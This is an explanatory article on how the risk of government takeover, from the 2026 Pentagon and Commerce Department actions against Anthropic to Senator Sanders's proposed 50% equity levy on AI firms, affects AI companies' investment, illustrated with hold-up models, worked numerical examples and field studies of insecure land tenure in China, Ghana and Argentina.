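# How the prospect of state takeover affects investment, safety spending and pay at AI firms

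## Why AI firms might expect a state takeover

In a state takeover, a government gains control of a company by buying or seizing its shares or by directing its operations. Governments have taken over railways, coal mines, banks and steelworks, sometimes paying the owners in full and sometimes paying nothing. In 2026, politicians in the United States openly discussed doing something similar to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

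The prospect of a state takeover can affect AI firms even if no takeover happens. These firms spend heavily on data centers, chips and research that will earn money, if at all, over several years. An owner who thinks the state may step in before then cannot be sure of collecting the earnings. That uncertainty affects how much the firm invests, what share of that goes to safety, how soon the owners take profits, what outsiders will pay for the shares, and whether engineers paid largely in stock have reason to stay.

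### Forms of takeover

People usually take "nationalization" to mean outright nationalization, in which the state takes over all or most of a firm's shares and appoints the people who run it. Expropriation is broader and covers any case in which a state takes private property, or most of its value, with or without payment.

A state can also take part of a company. In a forced transfer of shares, the firm gives the state a block of its stock and private owners keep the rest. The state's control then depends on the size of the block and its voting rights. Under compelled use, the owners keep every share, but the state orders the firm to supply its product on terms the state sets.

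Gradual control is harder to put a date on. The government gains a say over one decision after another through contract terms, security reviews, export rules and testing before release, until officials make many of the important choices even though the owners still hold the shares. Some analysts call this soft nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the far end of a range, and the real contest as one over who has custody of a model, who may use it and who decides on its release. On that view, a government interested mainly in cyber operations or weapons might get everything it wants without owning any shares.

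### The quantities that matter to an owner

Sunk investment (K) is spending that a firm cannot recover by selling or moving what it bought. Spending on electricity and staff time to train a model is sunk. Spending on chips is less so, because the firm can resell them. Once the money is sunk, a firm will usually carry on under worse terms, since stopping would not bring the money back. Economists call it hold-up when another party takes advantage of this by imposing worse terms after the money is spent.

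The takeover probability (p) is the chance, as the firm sees it, that a takeover happens before its investment has paid off. It depends on the yearly takeover risk (h), the chance of a takeover in any one year given that none has happened yet, and on how long the investment takes to pay off. If h stays the same for T years, then

p = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If the risk of a state takeover is 5% a year, the probability of one is about 23% over five years and 40% over ten. A yearly risk that looks small can greatly affect a long project.

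In practice, h, the yearly risk of takeover, may not be constant. A firm may expect a takeover at some threshold, such as a new capability, a revenue figure or a serious accident. The risk is then low until the firm gets close to the threshold and jumps when the firm reaches it. Unlike a change of government, reaching such a threshold is partly under the firm's control.

The owners' loss also depends on compensation. The compensation rule (C) is the formula that sets what they receive if the state takes the firm, and the recovery rate (c) is that payment as a share of what the firm was worth to them. If the probability of takeover is p, their expected loss as a share of the firm's value is p × (1 − c). With a takeover probability of 23% and a recovery rate of 60%, the expected loss is about 9%. If owners were certain of full payment, it would be zero however likely the takeover. But a state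 that promises generous terms today may be tempted to break them later, and the promise reduces the expected loss only if owners believe it. The state's ability to bind itself is called commitment.

The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. This protects owners best against outright nationalization. Courts do not ordinarily treat a tax, a procurement ban or an export rule as a taking, and the events of 2026 mostly involved measures of these types.

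### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The first of these events grew out of Anthropic's contract to supply Claude to the Pentagon, which ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cites people familiar with the meeting as saying that officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to use the software anyway.

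The Defense Production Act is a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in the act's core provision. The first lets the government require a firm to fill its orders first for a product the firm already sells. Agencies use this power regularly, and nobody in the Anthropic dispute questioned it. The second, the allocation power, lets the president force a firm to accept contracts and lets him allocate goods and services on conditions he thinks necessary. Presidents have barely used it since the Korean War, so its limits are unclear.

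The reach of the second power depends on what the government demands. If it demanded Claude without the contractual restrictions, officials could say that the product was the same and only the terms had changed, while Anthropic could answer that it sells no unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the statute's broad language somewhat favors the government in this argument. An order to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would look much more like a demand for a new product, and would raise free-speech questions that no court has settled. He adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. When Hegseth made the threat, the act's latest extension ran only through September 2026, so future use of the power depends on Congress renewing the act.

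Anthropic refused on February 26, and the Pentagon carried out the other threat. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the later court opinion. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

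A supply-chain designation is close to the opposite of a takeover, since it pushes a firm out of government work. Rozenshtein notes that it is hard to reconcile with the first threat, which assumed that the military could not do without Claude. Still, it attached a penalty to refusal that every other AI firm could see. The dispute was over terms of sale, not a capability threshold, and the company had three days to answer.

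The Pentagon used two legal provisions to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and courts have split over them. In August a federal judge in Northern California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block uses the military considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse wrote on November 20 that the full court probably would, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed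 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### The export controls of June

In a second intervention, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most advanced models at the time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could ensure compliance only by disabling both models for all customers. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a method of getting around the model's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without one. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

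The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The release came with conditions. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security problems proactively. Lutnick also wrote publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

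For eighteen days, officials decided who could use a private company's leading product without owning any part of the company. This is probably the best evidence that an AI firm should take gradual state control seriously. It is weaker evidence about ownership, because the government returned control of the product and took no shares. The Cairo Review's analysis concludes that agencies and cloud providers improvised the decision, and predicts that the episode will strengthen the case for a formal review process. A firm estimating h would find improvised decisions harder to plan for than a strict rule.

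### Equity stakes and the Sanders bill

On June 5 President Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, had just proposed that the government take half of each leading AI firm. Asked about Sanders, Trump replied that the two were not so far apart on economics, according to Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. The talks behind Trump's remarks were about shares that firms would give up voluntarily. The White House had published no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

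Sanders's plan is far more definite. On June 18 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate as a one-time tax that companies would pay in stock. It applies to any company with more than $200 million in annual gross receipts from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of the total. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue 100 more and give them all to the Treasury. The existing owners' stake would fall from the whole company to half, and they would receive nothing in return.

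Whenever the company later issued more stock, including stock for employees, it would also owe the government a matching amount. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the first payment would be due 90 days after enactment, and firms that qualified later would have 90 days from the date they qualified. This makes $200 million in AI sales a true threshold in the sense above, and it gives a growing company a reason to monitor how close it is to that figure. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so that the state took its half from the AI side only. Rules against relocation would apply to most firms that tried to leave the country.

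Under the bill, a seven-member commission would vote the state's shares and place as many directors on each board as the stake allowed. The president would nominate the commission's members from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The directors could lawfully pursue worker welfare, public safety and other listed goals even where these conflicted with the company's financial interests. Sanders said that the public must have the ability to slow AI down. His office valued the shares at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Because the state would hold half the stock and half the votes, private owners could not outvote it, so the bill is closer to nationalization than the word "tax" suggests.

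BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no action on Sanders's bill since it went to committee on the day it was introduced. Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, which weakens that obstacle. But unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his, and the president could veto it if it passed. The Congressional Research Service also expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

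### How likely is a full takeover?

Some people want to go further than Sanders. On the left, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not stay in the hands of a few rich men. On the right, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) scornfully described how readily Republicans had come to accept government ownership.

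The opposition also crosses party lines. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, conceded that the Sanders plan appealed to conservatives but warned that nationalization would speed up the merging of corporations and government, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that every major technological revolution has produced calls for sweeping political control. If so, the calls alone are weak evidence that a takeover is coming.

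The Cairo Review's analysis says the United States "is not close to formal nationalization today" but that soft nationalization is already under way. It expects government control to increase in stages, starting with reporting and model testing, then government permission for certain training runs and releases, then classified development and priority claims on computing power. It considers outright nationalization a serious option only if those stages fail to satisfy the government or a crisis occurs. A direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that officials could not settle quickly, and the leading AI developers are tied into cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products that a state would have trouble running. The analysis expects the Chinese government to steer its AI firms without seizing them, partly because a nationalized company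 might lose its best researchers.

Those obstacles apply in ordinary politics, but a government that came to believe superintelligence was near and dangerous might quickly find both the money and the legal authority for a takeover. The likelihood of a full takeover then depends mostly on how alarmed officials become, which nobody can forecast with much confidence. A firm that counts only outright nationalization as a takeover could reasonably consider one unlikely in the next few years. If it also counts orders about who may use its products and on what terms, it cannot treat the risk as remote, because one company received such an order in June.

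No US law currently sets a capability level at which the state would take over an AI firm. The Sanders bill has a revenue threshold. It also defines AI services partly by the computing power used to train a model (at least 10^25 operations), but this measures the size of a training run and only helps decide which businesses the tax covers. An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to models 30 days before release. According to Ackerman, Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let regulators block the release of a model that risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Blocking a release would not change who owns the company.

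Firms therefore have to guess what might trigger a takeover. The Cairo Review's analysis names four possible triggers: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger line, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. According to the analysis, the first would be stronger if the developer itself admitted that general release would be unsafe. Anthropic had already said something close to that about Mythos, which it gave only to selected companies and organizations responsible for critical software.

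## How the prospect of takeover changes what a firm invests

Economists studied how the risk of hold-up affects investment long before AI, starting with disputes between private companies.

### Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses the example of a printing press. A printer installs a press for a publisher at an agreed $5,500 a day. The printer just breaks even, because the press costs $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay for. Once the press is installed, the only other customer nearby would pay at most $3,500 a day. The publisher can then claim that business is bad and cut its payment to slightly more than $3,500, and the printer will accept because every alternative is worse. This gains the publisher almost $2,000 a day at the printer's expense. If there were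 no other customer nearby, the printer's only alternative would be to move the press, which would then earn $1,000 a day after running costs, and the amount at risk would rise to $3,000 a day.

A printer who expects this will buy a less specialized press or none at all. Both sides may also spend money just to strengthen their bargaining positions. For example, a publisher may keep spare presses it would not otherwise need. Hold-up therefore wastes resources as well as moving money from one party to the other. In a footnote, Klein and colleagues call its relevance to private investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious".

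The remedies they discuss include common ownership of the press and the newspaper, and long-term contracts that the two sides enforce in court or by threatening to take their business elsewhere. These work less well against a state. Common ownership would be the takeover itself, and a legislature can change the law that a court would apply, which leaves the threat of lost future business.

*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) summarizes Paul Grout's 1984 formal analysis of hold-up. Shareholders pay for a factory without a binding contract with the workers, then bargain with them over the returns. If the workers have any bargaining power, they capture part of the return, so the shareholders invest too little. The same logic applies if the other party is a government.

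Raymond Vernon had already described that case in 1971 as the "obsolescing bargain". A government offers a foreign mining company good terms because it cannot develop the mine alone. After digging the shaft, the company cannot take it away, so the government can demand more. Rich democracies also change the terms on sunk investments. Britain changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, raising it from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982.

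Economists have disagreed about how far Vernon's idea extends beyond mines and wells. In the Mexican car industry, local businesses came to depend on the foreign manufacturers and lobbied for them, so the manufacturers' bargaining position may have improved over time. AI firms share features with both industries. Like a mine, a data center cannot move. But a model loses much of its value once better ones appear, and a state that wants the next model still needs the people who would build it.

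### A numerical example

Suppose a firm spends K on a project that brings in revenue R(K) if the owners keep the firm. With probability p, the state takes over before the revenue arrives and pays compensation C(K). Owners who care only about the average outcome choose K to maximize

(1 − p)R(K) + pC(K) − K

Suppose a firm that invests K earns revenue R(K) = 20√K, with both amounts in billions of dollars. Returns diminish, so the first billion invested brings in $20 billion and the hundredth only about $1 billion. With no risk of takeover, the firm keeps investing until one more dollar of investment brings in one more dollar of revenue. That happens at K = 100, where revenue is $200 billion and profit is $100 billion.

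Now suppose there is a 30% chance of takeover without compensation. On average, the owners collect 70 cents of each dollar of revenue. They stop investing where 0.7 × 10/√K = 1, which gives K = 49 and revenue of 140. Their expected profit falls from 100 to 49.

Most of the 51 the owners lose goes to the state, which has a 30% chance of receiving 140, worth 42 on average. If the state runs the assets as well as the owners would, society loses only the remaining 9, which is the profit on investments the firm never made.

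| Takeover probability | Investment | Owners' expected profit | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 81 | 81 | 1 |
| 30% | 49 | 49 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Society's loss grows with the square of the probability of takeover, so a 30% risk causes nine times the loss of a 10% risk. This is because a firm first gives up the projects that are barely worth doing, and a small risk removes only those. The exact figures depend on the invented revenue formula. Compensation restores investment here only if it rises with the amount invested, since a flat payment of any size would leave investment (K) at 49.

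The loss of 9 also depends on how well the state runs what it takes. The surviving value (s) is the share of an investment's value to society that remains after a takeover. If s is one half, the project is worth less to society, so the best level of investment is about 72 instead of 100. The firm's investment of 49 is still too low, but by less. If a takeover would destroy the project, 49 would be the best level, and all of the harm would come from the takeover itself rather than from the firm's response to the risk of it.

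### When spending raises the risk

In the example so far, the firm cannot influence p. Under a capability threshold it can, because bigger training runs bring the threshold closer. If the probability of takeover is p(K), the best level of investment satisfies

(1 − p)R′(K) + pC′(K) − p′(K)(R − C) = 1

Here R′(K) and C′(K) are the extra revenue and compensation from one more dollar of investment, and p′(K) is the extra risk of takeover. The last term on the left, p′(K)(R − C), further deters investment because each additional dollar makes it more likely that the owners lose the project's revenue and receive only the state's compensation.

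This effect can be large. Suppose that every $1.5 billion of investment adds one percentage point to the risk of takeover, and that the state pays nothing. The firm then invests only $25 billion, at a takeover risk of about 17%. At that point, another dollar of investment would bring in $1.67 of expected revenue, but it would also raise the risk of losing $100 billion in revenue, which would cost the owners 67 cents in expectation. A firm facing a fixed risk of 17% would invest $69 billion. Even a flat payment raises investment in this case, because it narrows the gap between R and C.

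A sharp threshold can deter investment even more. Suppose a firm faces no risk of takeover until its spending reaches a certain level, and a 30% risk of takeover without compensation from that level up. If it crosses the threshold, its expected profit is at most 49. If the threshold is 10, the firm can make 53 without risk by spending just under that. In this example, the firm would stay below any threshold between about 8 and 100. Real firms would not know exactly where a capability threshold lay, so their risk would probably rise gradually over a range of spending.

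### Why states keep their promises, and when they stop

If states always seized what companies had built, companies would stop building. Thomas and Worrall explain why companies still invest when a state could seize their output. A state that does so gains once but loses the company's future investment. It will honor a deal not to seize if the company's future payments are worth more to it than what it could take today. Such a deal is self-enforcing, meaning that it holds without a court.

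Suppose the project in the earlier example repeats every year, the state receives a sixth of the profit, and it values money a year away at 90% of money today. At any time the state can seize a full year's revenue, after which the company leaves for good. If the company invests 100, the state can get 200 by seizing the revenue or 16.7 a year by honoring the deal, which is worth 167 in total, so it seizes. If the company invests 64, seizing and honoring the deal are each worth 160, which is just enough for the state to keep the deal. The company therefore deliberately underinvests so that the state won't gain from a seizure.

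The company can do better by paying the state little at first and more later. As the larger payments approach, the state has more to lose from a seizure, so the company can safely invest more. Investment therefore starts below the efficient level and rises, either reaching that level or leveling off below it, depending on how patient the state is. The published version, Thomas and Worrall (1994), links this to Vernon because the company's expected future returns decline over time.

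Some companies have built projects in stages for similar reasons. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a national energy program. It later resumed the project in six stages, and an executive said the company wanted to be sure "the incentives are still there".

The threat to stop investing has two weaknesses. After a seizure, the firm and the state might both want investment to resume, and a state that expects this has less reason to fear the threat. An American AI lab also cannot leave the United States as easily as a foreign company can leave its host country. But investors who see a seizure can still refuse to pay for new data centers, both at that lab and at others.

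A known end date removes the threat of losing future investment, which would otherwise deter the state from seizing the company's assets. In the final year there is no future investment to lose, so the state seizes whatever is there. The company foresees this and invests nothing that year. The state then has nothing to lose in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain end date does less damage because it only makes future investment worth less to the state.

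AI could create something like an end date for the state's need to keep investors' trust. If officials came to believe that one model would decide the rivalry with China, or could replace the engineers who built it, they would care much less about their reputation with investors in the next model. A firm that expected officials to think this way would have reason to cut investment well before such a model existed.

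Elections can shorten a government's horizon too. *Democracy and Expropriations* (Christensen, 2010) models a leader who expects to lose office and can take the gains from a seizure while leaving a successor with the lost investment. But voters may punish a leader for a seizure, and a court or legislature may overturn it. Christensen finds that more competition for office raises the risk of expropriation until competition passes a critical level, after which the fear of losing votes restrains the leader.

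### The Sanders bill's threshold

Suppose a company is worth V if its annual AI sales stay below $200 million, the threshold in the Sanders bill. If its sales cross that threshold, the existing owners keep only half of the company's new value, so they gain only if it becomes worth more than 2V.

For example, if investors value such companies at 20 times sales, a company with sales of $199 million is worth about $4 billion. At sales of $201 million, the owners' half would be worth about $2 billion. Sales would have to reach about $400 million before their half was worth $4 billion.

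Owners who expect very fast growth would cross the threshold anyway. It would hold back companies with more modest prospects, such as a robot maker that could grow by half but is unlikely to triple. Splitting a company in two would not keep it under the threshold, because the bill counts businesses under common control as one.

The largest companies are already far above the $200 million threshold. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic among those that would hand over stock. They could not escape the tax by shrinking, because under the bill before the U.S. Senate, one year above the threshold from 2026 onward seems to be enough to make a company subject to it.

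For these companies, the rule on new shares matters more than the threshold. Suppose a lab that has already paid the levy sells $1 billion of new shares and spends the money on a project that adds $1.5 billion to its value. It must give the Treasury one share for every share it sells, so private shareholders, old and new, get half of the added value, or $750 million. The new investors need shares worth the $1 billion they paid. The earlier private owners therefore lose $250 million, even though the project is worth 50% more than it cost. They gain only from projects worth more than twice their cost.

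This problem disappears if the lab pays for the project out of its own profits, because the Treasury then bears half the cost and receives half the return. The same is roughly true of borrowing. The rule would therefore matter least to profitable companies such as Microsoft and most to labs that rely on selling stock. In July, Bearer-Friend and Polcz noted in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced trillion-dollar stock market listings for the fall.

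### Can a levy be one-time?

Sanders calls the levy a one-time tax, although the rule on new shares makes it partly recurring. Economists see an advantage in a truly one-time tax, because taxing wealth that already exists cannot discourage anyone from creating it.

*Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel 2024) describes a 1980 model by Stanley Fischer in which people save first and the government taxes later. Before people save, a well-meaning government wants them to believe that it will not tax their savings. Once they have saved, the same government does best by taxing those savings heavily, because the tax can no longer change how much they saved. Economists call this change in the best policy time inconsistency. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott suggested that a majority of workers might rationally choose a constitution that limited their own power to expropriate the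 owners of capital. Hemel doubts that this is enough, because courts can reinterpret a constitution and governments can ignore it.

A one-time levy therefore leaves investment unharmed only if investors did not expect it and believe it will never happen again. Hemel's main example is Japan, which taxed the largest fortunes at 90% in 1946 and 1947 and then grew extraordinarily fast. He suggests that people saw the upheaval after the war as something that would not recur for generations. The occupying Allies had also effectively imposed the tax, and people could expect them to leave.

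The Sanders levy would be unexpected only for investments companies made before the idea became public. Anyone investing since June 2026 has had notice of it. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans supported the idea in a survey that month. A company founded after the bill passed would know about the levy from its first day.

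A promise never to repeat the levy would also be hard to believe, even if supporters argued that AI is a unique event, as the war was for Japan. The federal government has made 30 investment deals with companies since January 2025, worth $27 billion by Schena's count. In *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, DeHaven (2026) expects Democrats to cite these deals as a precedent for taking stakes in housing or health care. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose proposal Sanders adopted, have already suggested that a 2% levy on the stock of every company listed in the United States could pay for a trillion-dollar reparations fund.

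But rejecting the bill would not remove the fear of expropriation. Hemel points out that a government can seize wealth later whether or not it taxes wealth now, and that growing inequality may build support for a larger seizure. Moderate taxes now might make a larger seizure less likely, though he calls this speculative. Investment under the bill should therefore be compared with investment under whatever risk of expropriation firms would face without it.

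Bearer-Friend and Polcz make a similar comparison in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*. They argue that a tax set by law would treat AI firms more predictably than private deals with the president, and they cite the June order that took Anthropic's Fable model offline. That predictability has some value to owners, but the tax would take half the company. For owners who care only about the average outcome, that is as bad as a 50% chance of losing all of it without compensation. A firm that thought its risk of takeover was much lower would prefer that risk to the tax. OpenAI is reportedly considering voluntarily giving the government 5% of its shares, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider a mistake.

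The Hoover Institution warns that measures like the bill may reduce investment, discourage founders and push activity abroad. It thinks the harm could be greater in AI than in most industries, because the leading firms' work benefits thousands of other companies. If so, estimates based on the firms' own revenue would understate the loss to society. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) adds that the bill would probably lower the company values behind Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion. Neither critic estimates how much investment would be lost.

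Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the bill's academic authors, do not give a figure for the effect on investment either. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, they call any conclusion about future investment speculative, but think AI is probably lucrative enough to withstand the tax. They also mention the argument that tax policy already subsidizes AI heavily, so a new tax would only restore the balance.

A levy can reduce investment even when AI as a whole earns high returns. In the numerical example, the average dollar brings in two dollars when K is 100, yet the certain loss of half the revenue would cut investment to 25. The last projects a firm approves barely cover their costs, so a levy eliminates them. The bill's effect would depend on how many of the labs' planned projects are like this, which outsiders do not know.

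### When the threat raises investment

The prospect of takeover does not always reduce investment. Suppose several labs are approaching the same capability threshold, and the state will take over the whole industry when any of them crosses it. A lab that holds back gives up profit but hardly lowers the risk of takeover, because a rival will soon cross anyway. The threat therefore does almost nothing to discourage it from investing. If most of the profit goes to whichever lab reaches the threshold first, the threat may even lead labs to speed up and earn what they can before the takeover.

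The threat of takeover also pushes firms toward projects that pay back quickly. If the yearly risk of takeover without compensation is 5%, the firm in the example would invest 90 in a project that pays off after one year, 60 in one that takes five years and 36 in one that takes ten. A lab might therefore put less into a new data center and more into selling the models it already has. Its total spending could rise for a year or two while its long-term investment fell.

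Some spending makes a takeover less attractive to the state. Thomas and Worrall list several tactics that companies have used abroad: winning local support, splitting operations across countries, choosing technology that is hard to run without outside help, and innovating steadily. When spending has this effect, p′(K) is negative, and the extra term in the formula encourages investment. Schnitzer, in *Expropriation and Control Rights*, finds that the danger of gradual expropriation can cause underinvestment if the investor's alternative to staying is too weak, and overinvestment if it is too strong.

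To see how a firm could invest too much, suppose the risk of takeover is 50% for a very small firm and falls steadily as the firm invests more, reaching zero at an investment of 144. With no compensation, the firm in the example would invest the full 144. That is 44 more than would be best without any risk, and the extra spending, which mainly protects against takeover, would reduce its profit from 100 to 96. For an AI lab, such spending could instead increase the risk. If the lab became essential to the military, officials might be reluctant to disrupt it, or they might decide that they need to control it.

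Firms may also invest too much if they expect the state to rescue them. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of failing and bringing in nothing. Without a rescue, the firm invests 49, which is also best for society. If it expects the state to take over a failed project and repay everything the firm spent, it invests 100, and society is worse off by 9, the same loss as in the original example.

Baker, in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, has a similar worry from the left. He thinks AI is most likely in a massive bubble and that the fund would end up giving public money to the billionaires who own the companies. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses, and the bill prohibits using the fund to rescue an insolvent AI company. But that ban covers only the fund's money, so Congress could still pay for a rescue in some other way, and it might be more willing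 to if the public already owned half of the company.

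## Measured effects of insecure ownership on investment

Economists compare the investment of people whose ownership is insecure with that of neighbors whose ownership is more secure, in places where the difference in security is unrelated to how much either group wants to invest. They rely on these comparisons because nobody can randomly assign firms a higher risk of takeover, expropriation is rare, and most records of it describe whole countries. Most of the evidence comes from farms, small factories and poor suburbs.

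### Long-lasting and short-lived inputs in China

The closest match to the yearly takeover risk (h) comes from villages in northeast China. Village leaders there control most farmland and sometimes reallocate plots between households, partly to keep holdings equal as families grow and shrink. In *Hazards of Expropriation*, Jacoby, Li and Rozelle (2002) used a 1995 survey of 727 farm households in 31 villages. They estimated each plot's risk of reallocation from how long households had held their plots. The risk for the median plot was about 11% a year. Farmers knew their contract's end date for only about a third of the plots.

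Jacoby and colleagues then compared two kinds of fertilizer. Organic fertilizer, a mixture of manure and other farm waste, takes days of work to spread and improves the soil for four or five years. Chemical fertilizer lasts one season. Where the risk was 10% higher (11% a year instead of 10%, for example), farmers used about 4% less organic fertilizer but not clearly less chemical fertilizer. If they had used less because they were poor or unskilled, they would probably have used less of both, so the contrast is good evidence that the risk itself was responsible. The result also fits the model in the previous section, in which the threat of takeover mostly deters spending that pays back slowly.

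The main weakness of the study by Jacoby and colleagues is that almost all the variation in risk was between villages, which may differ in other ways. For example, leaders may move plots less often where organic fertilizer matters more to the harvest. The result hardly changed when the researchers accounted for each village's productivity, but they measured productivity only roughly. They also found no effect of risk on crop rotation or on the time farmers spent maintaining their land, both of which might count as investment.

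Farmers clearly responded to the risk, but the loss to society was small. Jacoby and colleagues estimated that guaranteeing tenure for 15 or 30 years would raise the value of the median plot by less than 1%, because organic fertilizer adds little to the harvest. Leight (2013), in *Reallocating wealth?*, used past reallocations to predict current risk and found much greater harm from the same policy. In her estimates, a higher chance of losing the plot reduced both farm inputs and production by about one standard deviation, a large drop. Because the two studies differ so much, no single figure from either is a safe guide to another industry.

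### When investing changes the risk

Investment can also make ownership more secure. A farmer who plants trees may strengthen his claim to the land, so improved land would tend to be secure even if security did not encourage investment. Besley (1995), in *Property Rights and Investment Incentives*, examined this possibility in two regions of Ghana. He set out three ways land rights could encourage investment: owners worry less about losing the land, they can borrow against it, and they can sell or rent it. Jacoby and colleagues report that Besley found farmers' tree planting responded to their land rights, but they say that expropriation was not an important problem in rural Ghana and that his analysis is mainly about the right to transfer land. If so, it is only indirect evidence about takeovers.

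Expropriation does seem to have mattered in Akwapim, another part of Ghana. *The profits of power* (2008) reports that people outside the local networks of power were much more likely to lose a field while it lay fallow. Powerful people invested more in the fertility of their land and had higher yields. Leaving a field fallow is an investment because it lets the soil recover, but here it also exposed the holder to expropriation. An AI firm would face a similar problem if larger training runs brought it closer to a takeover threshold. The evidence that insecure ownership caused the lower investment is weaker, because powerful farmers may also have had better land or more money.

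In 2002, Brasselle, Gaspart and Platteau reported "puzzling evidence" from Burkina Faso. People there invested to secure their land. In the terms of the previous section, p′(K) was negative, meaning that investment reduced the risk of losing the land. Once the economists allowed for this, they found no reliable effect of security on investment.

A comparison of AI labs would have the same problem. The labs that spend most are also the most likely to attract officials' attention, so high spending and high takeover risk would go together even if fear of a takeover was reducing spending at every lab.

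### Land titles in Buenos Aires

A land expropriation in Argentina came closer to a random experiment. In 1981 about 1,800 families occupied wasteland on the outskirts of Buenos Aires, believing that it belonged to the state, but it was privately owned. In 1984 the province passed a law to expropriate the owners, with compensation, and give the families legal title. The owners of eight of the thirteen tracts accepted the compensation, and families there received titles from 1989. The owners of the other five went to court, so families there had to wait. The plots in the two groups were nearly identical, and the families had no influence over the owners' decisions.

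Galiani and Schargrodsky (2010), in *Property Rights for the Poor*, compared the two groups using surveys from 2003 and 2007. Families with titles had 12% more built space, and their homes scored 37% higher on an overall quality index. Titles made little difference to credit, so the families probably built more because they felt surer of keeping their homes. Cameron, Whitney and Winters (2015), in *The effects of land titling on the urban poor*, reanalyzed the data and confirmed the results, but without the original questionnaires or raw data they could not check how Galiani and Schargrodsky had constructed their measures.

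Some of the original families had moved away before the surveys. Families who had arrived before 1986 still occupied 70% of the plots where titles were offered, but only 62% of the others. If titles persuaded the families most eager to build to stay, the estimates would be too high. Galiani and Schargrodsky partly dealt with this by looking separately at families who received titles only in 1998, after one of the court cases ended. Those families had moved away at about the same rate as families without titles.

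A bigger limitation for this question is that families without titles kept living on their plots rent-free for two decades. The study therefore compares legal ownership with long, undisturbed possession, and does not measure how people respond to a given risk of losing what they have built.

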